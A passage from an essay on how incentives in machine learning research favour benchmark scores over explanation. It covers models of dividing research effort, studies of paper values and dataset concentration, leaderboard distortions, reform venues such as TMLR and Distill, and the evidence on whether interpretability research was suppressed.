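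When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the 25% hypotheses without their having to work for them, effort collapsed as before. Good hypotheses sustained careful work only if labs had to put effort into finding them. Even then, the careless state remained stable, so a field that started too close to it would remain careless.

Competition for scores could encourage explanation. If understanding a network tells a researcher which change to try next, her lab will post better scores and train more students. This is the best theoretical reason to expect such an effect, but it applies only to explanations that help raise scores.

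### The reward for being first

Competition can also push researchers away from the popular approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and "they are still working on the problem". Each chemist has made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if a few of them had built models instead.

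Suppose that *n* people working on a method give it a success probability of *p*(1 − e^(−*cn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited staff and *c* is how quickly extra people help. If the two methods never both succeed, the best number of people to put on the first method, out of *N*, is:

*n* = (*cN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*c*

With 20 chemists, *c* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, this gives 13 or 14 people on X-rays and the rest on guesswork. The chance of success is then about 59%, compared with 52% if all 20 use X-rays.

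Scientists' desire for credit may help to divide effort among research programmes. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and the others get almost none, however close they were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way to spread effort across programmes for society's benefit. If 20 chemists all use X-rays and each is equally likely to be first, each has a 2.6% chance of getting the credit. One who switches to guesswork has a 2.9% chance, because she has no rivals there. In this example two chemists end up switching, which raises the chance of success to between 55% and 56%. The incentive moves effort in the right direction, but the result is still well short of the best split.

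Scientists can respond like this only if they know what their rivals are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal payoffs. They rewarded each scientist for how much she added to her project's chance of success, another scheme that Strevens analysed. When all the scientists could see each other's choices, they divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see only about half as far, most chose the easier project, and when they could see even less far, nobody worked on the harder one. Machine learning researchers can read each other's preprints, which should help, but nobody can keep up with all the work in a field where a single conference receives more than 20,000 submissions.

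Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A new top benchmark score nearly meets that condition. An explanation of a network often doesn't, because researchers may disagree for years about whether it is right, which makes it hard to credit whoever found it first. The priority rule is therefore better at spreading researchers across different ways to raise a score than at moving them from scores to explanation. Even among ways to raise scores, it did not prevent the concentration on deep learning that Koch and Peterson found. That isn't necessarily a failure of the rule, because in Kitcher's formula everyone should use the same method if its advantage is large enough.

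### When papers and reviews become cheap

AI tools that write papers could change these incentives even if the rewards stay the same. Liu and colleagues explore this with their model, in which authors choose between safe and exploratory work and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Explanatory work can be quite safe, as when an interpretability paper applies a familiar method. But explanatory work that reviewers find unfamiliar or slow to check faces the same problem as exploratory work.

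In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Producing a safe paper subtracts 0.1 from her gain, and producing an exploratory one subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of safe papers and 65% of exploratory ones, so she can expect to gain 0.35 from a safe paper and 0.45 from an exploratory one. If an AI tool lets her produce two safe papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, she can expect to gain 0.70 from the safe papers, which is more than she would gain from the exploratory one, even though every reviewer is still careful.

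The community can end up worse off without publishing any less. In the original example, without the faster writing, 65% of papers are accepted in either stable state. The accepted work is worth 0.65 per submission when authors explore and reviewers are careful, and 0.39 when authors play it safe and reviewers are not careful. This loss depends on the assumption that a safe paper has only 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one. When Liu and colleagues assumed that a safe paper was worth 20% more than an exploratory one, the state with safe papers and less careful review produced more value, at 0.78 per submission.

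They also tested remedies. To guarantee a recovery in the main example, the organisers would have to send more than 75% of submissions to separately funded careful reviewers whose verdicts were final. A temporary reward for careful reviewing also worked if it lasted long enough for authors to change their habits.

All of these results come from mathematical proofs and simulations with invented values, not from conference data. Liu and colleagues do cite experiments on individual steps. In one, automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of AI-written papers about experiments that never took place. In another, human assessors of 139 Austrian grant proposals tended to choose those that people rated as more novel, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did not.

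## How strongly do papers and reviewers favour benchmark gains?

Most of the evidence on how strongly papers favour benchmark gains comes from researchers who collected large numbers of papers and counted what was in them. These counts can show what authors emphasise, but they are weaker evidence of what reviewers want, because they cover public papers and leave out those that authors abandoned.

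### What influential papers claim for themselves

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable in research. They identified 59 of these "values".

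| What the paper mentions | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance (including accuracy and state-of-the-art results) | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Possible negative consequences | 2% |

Nearly every paper (96%) praised performance somewhere, but a single sentence was enough to count, so the figure does not show that performance was the main point of those papers. But the researchers did not code the results sections, where most of the scores would be, so the figure is not just a product of results tables.

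Understanding was also among the 59 values. It ranked below novelty, so it appeared in at most 77% of the papers, though it may still have been common. One of the coded sentences comes from a paper on why batch normalisation works, written several years after the technique had spread because it raised scores. Papers seeking to explain a technique could evidently be among the field's most cited. Authors can also praise performance and understanding in the same paper, so the coding doesn't show how much of one they gave up for the other.

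Of the 100 papers, one discussed possible negative consequences and another mentioned them in passing. The other 98 didn't mention any, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. About two thirds of the 100 didn't mention any need of society that the work might serve. All of these papers predate the broader impact statements that NeurIPS began to require in 2020, so the findings may not hold for papers published today. The coders also looked for harms of any kind, such as surveillance and disinformation, so their count doesn't measure attention to existential risk specifically.

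Pairs of coders worked independently on 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. This figure overstates the coding's reliability because most values are absent from most sentences, so two people who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the coders reached only 0.45 on which values each paper contained. They agreed better on how the values ranked by frequency (0.80 on a different scale that also ends at 1), and this ranking matters most here.

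Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used software instead of human readers in a larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They searched 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 using word lists for ten values. Computer vision abstracts stood out for emphasizing performance, generalizability and novelty, while those in human-computer interaction and other interdisciplinary fields mentioned openness more and novelty less. Researchers in computer architecture and operating systems also stress performance, so this emphasis is not unique to machine learning.

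Over the decade, abstracts in the AI subfields came to mention seven of the ten values more often. If authors had been replacing other goals with performance, I'd expect mentions of several other values to fall as mentions of performance rose. But this is weak evidence about the research itself, because an abstract is partly an advertisement and adding a phrase about understanding takes an author almost no effort.

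### The same few datasets

Counting the datasets that papers use avoids the problem of boastful abstracts, because using a dataset takes some work. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and scores. (Koch also co-wrote the history of benchmarking with Peterson.) For the main analysis, the team sorted 26,691 papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition or image generation, and measured how evenly the papers on each task were spread across the available datasets.

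They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average, then:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose papers use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and each of the others 10 times. The formula gives 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

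By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language processing, and was not clear in some versions of the analysis.

Researchers had plenty of other datasets to choose from, but most did not use the ones built for their own task. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been built for that task, yet 57.8% of the papers used a dataset borrowed from another task. Image generation was an extreme case, where only about 7.5% of papers tested on data made for that task.

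*DataFinder* (2023) also found that, among papers that use a public dataset, more than half in every field used at least one of that field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car. *AgentExpt* (2025), which covers 108,825 papers, reports that the reuse rate for baselines, the existing methods that authors compare with their own, has stayed above 70% in recent years. Its totals average about five baselines and three datasets per paper.

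Authors would concentrate on a few datasets if they were chasing scores that reviewers recognise, but also if they simply wanted to compare their results with other people's, which is the main argument for having benchmarks. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy and that only a few institutions can afford to build certain datasets, but they object to the degree of concentration and to who benefits. Researchers at twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses in the catalogue, which gives those institutions a lot of influence over what everyone else works on.

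One remedy is to give people credit for building datasets. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the study by Koch and colleagues won a best paper award there. In 2024 the track received roughly 1,800 submissions and accepted about a quarter. Koch and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Their data suggest that researchers already had more new datasets than they were willing to use, and the track rewards people for building datasets, not for taking the risk of testing on unfamiliar ones. Koch and colleagues also wanted funding for less wealthy institutions.

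### Do reviewers reject papers that miss the top score?

Many researchers believe that reviewers favour benchmark gains. In a 2019 blog post, Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, called this habit "reject-if-not-SOTA" (state of the art), and Birhane and colleagues cite her for the claim that some reviewers treat a top score as necessary. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues acknowledge a personal interest at the start of *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), saying that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results and that they found this frustrating.

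ICLR tells reviewers that the lack of a state-of-the-art result is not by itself a ground for rejecting a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, lists failure to beat the latest state of the art among lazy reasons for criticising a paper. It notes in its reviewing guidelines that a paper can offer something else, such as efficiency, fairness or a model that is easier to interpret. Organisers probably wouldn't give these warnings if no reviewer needed them, but the warnings don't show how common the problem is.

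No published study appears to have measured how much a state-of-the-art result changes a paper's chance of acceptance.

To test convincingly how strongly reviewers favour benchmark gains, a conference could send them two versions of the same paper, identical except that the new method ranks first in one results table and third in the other. Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones would not answer the question, because papers with better scores may also have better ideas and more careful experiments. The test seems feasible, since NeurIPS has twice run experiments on its own reviewing, although the organisers would have to invent some results.

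Authors' choices about what to submit also make it harder to infer reviewers' preferences from published papers. Suppose that 40 of every 100 projects beat the state of the art. Authors submit 90% of these but only 20% of the others, because they assume reviewers won't like the others. That makes 36 submissions with a top score and 12 without. If reviewers ignore scores and accept a quarter of each group, 75% of the accepted papers will still report a new state of the art. Authors' beliefs about reviewers can therefore fill the literature with winning methods even if those beliefs are false. Karl and colleagues describe this kind of self-censorship, in which researchers quickly abandon a method that fails to win.

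They also suggest that reviewers now use accuracy as a proxy for the significance, relevance and novelty that conferences ask them to judge. More papers that report improvements then get published, and authors learn to submit more of them.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, tries to stop reviewers from treating benchmark gains as a measure of a paper's merit. It asks them whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper whose method comes third on a benchmark can meet both criteria if it reports that result accurately. I think this is the best designed of the reforms, because it changes the standard for every submission instead of creating a separate category for unusual ones. Its weakness is that a student looking for a job gains less from a TMLR paper than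 from a NeurIPS paper unless employers value the two equally.

### When the gains are not what they seem

If a better score helps authors, they have a reason to get one by any means the rules allow. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed four bad habits that they saw in papers of the time. Authors presented speculation as explanation. They failed to identify the source of an improvement, for instance by crediting a new design for a gain that came from careful tuning. They used mathematics to impress the reader, and they named technical ideas with words that have flattering everyday meanings.

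One of their examples of speculation was the original explanation of batch normalisation, which other researchers had repeated as though it were established. They blamed the habits partly on rapid growth, which had left too few experienced reviewers, and partly on incentives. They argued from selected examples and did not count how common each habit was. The paper describes the field before large language models, though its complaint about unexplained gains still applies.

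Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested that complaint in one subfield in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar things close together, so that two photographs of the same bird, for example, are nearer to each other than to a photograph of another species. Recent papers had often claimed more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods.

The comparisons were unfair. Some authors had built their new method on a stronger network than the older methods had used, then credited the method with the whole difference. Many had also used the test images to choose their settings. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same automated tuning, which did not use the test images. Under these conditions the improvements over the years were "marginal at best", and some of the oldest methods did about as well as the newest.

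This is consistent with the finding that ImageNet rankings held up on new photographs. That study compared complete systems, while Musgrave and colleagues asked which part of a system produced the improvement. A field can make real progress on its scores while its papers are wrong about the cause, which is the more serious problem for anyone who cares about explanation.

Companies can also distort scores by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site used these votes to produce a ranking that companies often quoted. It also let some companies test unreleased models in private and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before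 it released its Llama 4 models.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. If 27 equally good models each have a random error in their measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor who submits one model of the same quality gets no such advantage. In practice the variants differ, so some of the advantage comes from finding a model that voters do prefer, but the published score still overstates how much they prefer it.

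Some of the researchers behind this analysis worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of it and replied that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another one chooses to submit more tests. That is a reasonable point about access, but the statistical bias remains unless voters score the chosen model again from scratch.

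Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) have proposed that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, where papers like *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, by Musgrave and colleagues, would be typical. Such papers are scarce. As Karl and colleagues observe, a researcher who reimplements and compares existing methods could spend the same months on a new method and have a much better chance of publishing it. Still, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* appeared in the main programme of a leading computer vision conference, so such work can be accepted without a separate track. A separate track also wouldn't change the fact that the people best qualified to review a refutation are often the ones whose work it refutes.

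### Papers about failures and papers about ideas

Karl and colleagues want conferences to publish more negative results, meaning findings that a method doesn't predict significantly better than existing ones. They distinguish between showing that an established method fails and showing that a new one fails. Reviewers are already fairly receptive to the first kind. In a famous 1994 example, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues showed why certain networks struggled to learn from long sequences, which gave other researchers a definite problem to solve.

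New methods that fail are harder to publish, and Karl and colleagues argue that leaving failures unreported is wasteful. If ten groups try the same unsuccessful idea and none of them reports it, an eleventh group will spend its time and computing budget on it as well. They cite theoretical work by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which researchers themselves benefit from sharing failures, but only if competition is not too fierce, which is discouraging for a field as competitive as machine learning.

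Critics also question whether the top-scoring methods are useful. Roberts and colleagues (2021) started with 2,212 studies of machine learning for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. They examined the 62 that passed a quality screen and found none of the models fit for clinical use, even though many of the papers reported high accuracy. This is strong evidence that a model can score well and still be useless, but researchers were working unusually fast at the time.

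I think the case for publishing failed new methods is weaker than the case for publishing failures of old ones. A new method can fail because the idea is wrong, because the code has a bug or because its authors stopped tuning it too early, and a reader often can't tell which. The number of ideas that don't work is also unlimited. A negative result is worth a reviewer's time when many people expected the method to succeed and the authors can explain why it failed.

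Existing outlets for negative results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues report that a journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little activity in recent years. A NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still running in 2023, but a workshop paper counts for less than a conference paper. NeurIPS's decision to recognise negative results as a kind of contribution in 2026 may matter more, because it applies to papers that carry the conference's full prestige.

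In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers to judge a paper by its idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does. Researchers would work out what pattern the claim predicts in a real model (its "signature") and design an experiment to look for it.

One example is mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of examples:

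*x* = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂

If *x*₁ is a photograph of a cat, *x*₂ is one of a dog and λ is 0.7, the network trains on a blend that is 70% cat and learns to label it 70% cat. This is meant to make the network behave more smoothly between its training examples, so its output should change roughly in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1. A researcher can check this on a modest computer, and the result is informative whether or not the network tops a leaderboard.

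This is a good description of how to test an explanation. It is less convincing as evidence that the field suppresses such work, because mixup and the paper's other two examples are all well known. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that much of the most insightful research already follows this pattern, but complains that authors and reviewers rarely emphasise it. The mixup paper also reported improved accuracy, so we can't infer from its success how reviewers would have treated the idea without that improvement.

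Both of these calls for reform were published as position papers at ICML, which opened a track for such papers in 2024. NeurIPS followed in 2025. These tracks have given critics of the reward system a prestigious place to publish, which is some evidence that the field is willing to listen. But a position paper earns its author credit for arguing that negative results and ideas deserve more recognition, while a researcher with an actual negative result still has to get it past the ordinary reviewers.

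### Who can still compete on scores?

When AlexNet won in 2012, a small research group had a fair chance of setting a record. By 2018, some records required a lot of money. A search for better network designs, mentioned in one of the papers that Birhane and colleagues coded, used 450 graphics chips for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that one experiment would cost $65,000 to $86,000. Training a leading language model in 2026 costs far more.

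The share of the most cited papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Birhane and colleagues compare this with Ahmed and Wahed's count of all papers, in which the corporate share had reached only 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS by 2019. Of the highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019, 81% still had ties to a university. Many academics were apparently producing highly cited papers by working with companies.

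Karl and colleagues argue that rewarding the state of the art under these conditions makes participation depend on access to computing power. Diaz-Rodriguez adds that large laboratories can divide the extra experiments reviewers request among many people, which a doctoral student can't do.

Saturation has made things worse, at least on older tests. When leading models score near the maximum, the remaining gains are small and chance accounts for more of them. If the best model gets 98% on a test of 500 questions, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points means two more correct answers, while the standard error is about 0.6 points. Even before the current wave of saturation, Karl and colleagues cited competitions on the website Kaggle in which the winner's advantage was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. New, harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement, but mostly for those who can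 afford the strongest models.

Academics can still compete for the best small model, or the best result on specialised data such as medical scans. They can also build the tests used to evaluate companies' models. But most of them can't train a general model that beats the leading companies' models, so a rule requiring the best overall score would now exclude nearly every university group.

This may give academics less reason to pursue higher scores. In the two-task model, with *k* = 0.5 and a reward of 0.6 for explanation, lowering the reward for scores from 1 to 0.8 doubles a researcher's effort on explanation, from 0.13 to 0.27. A professor who can't get the top score on ImageNet's successors gives up less by studying how the top-scoring models work. But her students can still join a company that rewards better scores more than ever, and those who stay in academia may prefer to write another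 benchmark.

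## Has research on model internals been held back?

If reviewers prefer papers with higher benchmark scores, research on how models work, called interpretability, should be hard to publish, and the field should stay small. It was small for most of the 2010s, but reviewers are only one possible reason. Few researchers may have known how to do the work, and many thought it hopeless. Some researchers also published without peer review, so reviewers could not block their work.

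### What conferences accepted in the 2010s

The usual ways of scoring a model need only its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reasons that people who also ask for an explanation must want something the score leaves out. His example is a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients who also had asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care. More test data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, as with the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves.

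Lipton complained that conferences often published work on interpretability without asking what the word meant, not that they rejected it. Some authors meant that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, others that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, and others that a second program could supply a plausible account of a decision afterwards. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its training is well understood, but with 10,000 inputs nobody can keep the whole model in mind.

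Loose definitions may have hurt careful researchers more than hostile reviewers did, because that vagueness made it harder to distinguish a tested explanation from an attractive picture.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) struggled at first to find an audience for research on model internals. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability for language models, describes how that changed. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at the main conference. Some of the new interest came from benchmarks, because transformers, the network design behind today's language models, had risen to the top of the standard NLP rankings and people wanted to know how they worked.

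General machine learning conferences were less welcoming to language research of any kind. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference. A paper on the internals of a language model could therefore look marginal simply because it was about language.

Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, wrote that it could be difficult to publish a deep learning paper without a table of state-of-the-art results. He thought a qualitative understanding of what a model does was just as important. This is one researcher's impression, written after he had published in Distill, an online journal founded partly to fix the bias towards scores.

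### What Distill tried, and why it stopped

The journal Distill operated from 2016 to 2021. Olah and Carter explain the thinking behind it in *Research Debt* (2017). They compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain that gets taller with every new result. They argue that good explanations make the climb easier, but that few researchers write them.

If an author spends effort *a* on explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* on understanding it, the total effort is *a* + *bN*. Suppose an author spends 50 extra hours on an article and saves each of 1,000 readers 15 minutes. The readers save 250 hours in total, but all 50 extra hours come from the author. Olah and Carter say that most good researchers don't make their work obscure on purpose, but that explaining it better isn't worth the time it would take away from getting new results. Explanation and new results compete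 for effort, as the tasks do in the two-task model. People who want to specialise in explanation also lack a career path, because others don't see their work as a real research contribution.

Olah and Carter were writing about explaining research to people, which is different from explaining what happens inside a model. One of Distill's best-known articles is about momentum, a standard technique for training models, and does not examine the inside of a trained network. But the journal also published a good deal of interpretability research, and its standards suited that work. Reviewers were asked whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated extremely well and was open about its weaknesses, none of which required a better score. Greydanus writes that a typical conference paper identifies a shortcoming in earlier methods and proposes a better one, while Distill's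 authors worked more like natural scientists. In *Activation Atlases*, for example, they observed the features of a vision model, formed a hypothesis about what the features did and then checked it. Olah, one of the journal's editors, told Greydanus that it favoured such questions "because there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss" (its error on test data).

The journal Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations for its first 12 papers. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, though the editors admitted that a high average is easier to maintain with so few papers.

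Articles for the journal Distill were exhausting to produce. One often took its authors more than 100 hours, and volunteer editors spent another 20 to 80 hours helping with some of them. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a break that became permanent. The editors had hoped that if a proper journal published explanations and interactive articles, authors would get academic credit for them and produce more. After four years they no longer believed this, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones were not impressed by a new journal. They had also decided that the main obstacle was the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it needed, not the lack of a venue.

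Running a journal had also been hard because editors mentored authors whose articles they might then have to reject. They also held back some of their own articles because critics saw the journal as a way to promote its editors.

Distill's failure counts against the idea that reviewers at the big conferences were the main obstacle, since a respectable alternative with different standards attracted few papers. Rewards may still have mattered, because Distill couldn't change what hiring committees counted. Its articles also took a lot of work, partly because of their interactive diagrams, which an ordinary interpretability paper doesn't need. The editors were reporting their own judgement and gave no data on authors' careers.

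Researchers' belief that the work was impossible may have mattered as much as how it was rewarded. In a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were black boxes that no one could understand. He cautions that his account reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But if most researchers shared that view, few would have tried to study the inside of a network even for a generous reward. On this evidence, interpretability in the 2010s was a small field at some disadvantage in general machine learning conferences, but reviewers had not excluded it.

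### Why Anthropic's researchers publish on their own website

Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published *Circuits*, a series of articles in Distill in which they tried to work out what individual neurons in a vision model did and how they were connected. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Other researchers were finding saliency maps unreliable.

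Members of the group then moved to Anthropic, turned to language models, and put their new articles on their own website. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains that they thought interpretability benefited from interactive articles and would once have sent theirs to Distill. Because Distill was on hiatus, they followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who made websites for his projects.

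Olah had also helped draft Distill's announcement, which argued that most papers would be better off without a journal. Authors already ask colleagues for comments before they submit. Those colleagues want to help someone they know, while official reviewers are overloaded and have to decide whether to accept the paper.

The website also publishes work that no conference would take. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team shared preliminary findings, including minor points it was unlikely to write a paper about. It asked readers to treat these like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and repeated the request in *Circuits Updates* (2025). A doctoral student could post such notes too, but they would help her career less than that of an employee whose company already values the work.

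Many other researchers in AI safety stayed away from conferences. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research until mid-2023 appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of this community opposed publication altogether because they feared that a better understanding of models would help people build more dangerous ones.

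Others thought conferences were too slow or not worth the trouble. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023 David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside academia for not publishing. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. A shortage of conference papers from this group is therefore poor evidence that reviewers were rejecting their work.

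Anthropic's researchers kept to this practice after the field had become popular. On 6 July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on the same site. Its summary, as relayed by RSS Parrot's automated *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, describes a small set of internal representations that Anthropic's model Claude can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The team can make such a large claim without a conference's approval because people read what Anthropic publishes. However, outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself unless the company gives them access to the model's internals.

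### Do other researchers use this work?

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that other researchers value interpretability work. The paper tested, within NLP, the common complaint that this work produces interesting observations but doesn't affect how anyone builds models.

Mosbach and colleagues began with all the papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Using the database Semantic Scholar, they added every paper that cited or was cited by one of these, which gave them a network of 185,384 papers. They took the conference papers' subject areas from official records and trained a program to guess the others from title and abstract. In two checks, the program was right about interpretability 78% and 88% of the time. Because some papers in the network therefore have the wrong label, they also checked their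 findings on the papers whose areas they knew.

Average citation counts can be misleading. If nine papers have 5 citations each and a tenth has 1,000, the average is 104.5, which describes none of them. The team used the citation success index instead:

CSI = *P*(*c*ₐ > *c*ᵦ)

Here *c*ₐ is the number of citations of a randomly chosen interpretability paper, and *c*ᵦ is the number for a randomly chosen paper from another area in the same year. An index above 50% favours interpretability. The index was 57.1% against machine translation in 2023, and only two areas, ethics and large language models, did better than interpretability in a direct comparison that year.

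Most of the citations came from outside the area, although this was also true of other areas. Interpretability papers were unusually good at connecting different parts of the network. To measure this, Mosbach and colleagues used betweenness centrality, which is based on the shortest chains of citations between pairs of papers:

*B*(*v*) = Σ σₛₜ(*v*) / σₛₜ

For each pair of papers *s* and *t*, σₛₜ is the number of shortest chains between them, and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through paper *v*. After scaling for network size, the median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median paper on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

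These results don't rule out unfair reviewing. If reviewers hold interpretability papers to a higher standard, the ones they accept will be better on average and should collect more citations. The figures do show that other researchers are willing to use interpretability papers once they are published.

Comparing the acceptance rate for interpretability papers with the overall rate would be a more direct test. The overall rates at the latest NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were between 24.5% and 27.4%. If each of 1,000 interpretability papers had a 26% chance of acceptance, the standard error of their acceptance rate would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A rate of 20% would then be too low to explain by chance, though the papers could still have been weaker. Mosbach and colleagues could not calculate this rate because they counted only accepted papers and excluded those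 three conferences.

Research on model internals grew rapidly at ACL and EMNLP, which published 90 papers in the area in 2020 and 160 in 2023, an increase of 78%. No other area with its own track throughout that period grew as fast, so the field does not appear to have been suppressed at these two conferences.

### What NLP researchers said about it

The team also surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. All but five of the 138 considered it important. Most agreed that without it, progress over the previous five years would have been possible but slower. Only nine said it didn't affect their own work.

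| Effect on the respondent's own work | Works on interpretability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their results | 64% | 59% |

People who like interpretability were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, and only five full professors took part, so the sample underrepresents the people who hire. Respondents who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it thought it contributed less to progress than other respondents did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may see only the most successful papers.

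Respondents were most likely to call interpretability very important for research on bias (72%) and reasoning (63%). For engineering large language models, 31% said it was not important, the highest share for any of the five subfields in the survey.

The citation data fit this pattern. Interpretability research has influenced many papers outside its own field, but it has not been a major influence on most of the famous ones. Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from other areas that Semantic Scholar lists as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method, so the work does help people build things. But of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 owed little or nothing to it. These were mostly widely used datasets, models and methods.

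These findings depend on a broad definition. Mosbach and colleagues counted any work meant to give a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or what happens inside them. Some of the influential papers they mention introduced benchmarks for stereotypical bias in models, which researchers can use without looking inside a model. The study is therefore strong evidence that NLP rewarded analysis, but weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability, much of which appeared on websites that the initial set of papers left out.

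Some respondents objected to judging interpretability by its usefulness. One wrote of interpretability, "Without it, we're not doing science." Another said that the field's idea of usefulness came from outside social pressures rather than from science. Critics of benchmarks hold a similar view, and counting citations can't establish whether it is right.

### Two groups with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers used the word "mechanistic" in at least four ways. The strictest sense requires a claim about causes. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" can predict that the next letter is "B", and Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced this ability to attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in a text. Some heads find an earlier "A", and others pick up the letter that followed it. Researchers also used the word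 more loosely for any study of a network's internals, for interpretability in general, or for work by members of the community that had grown up around AI safety.

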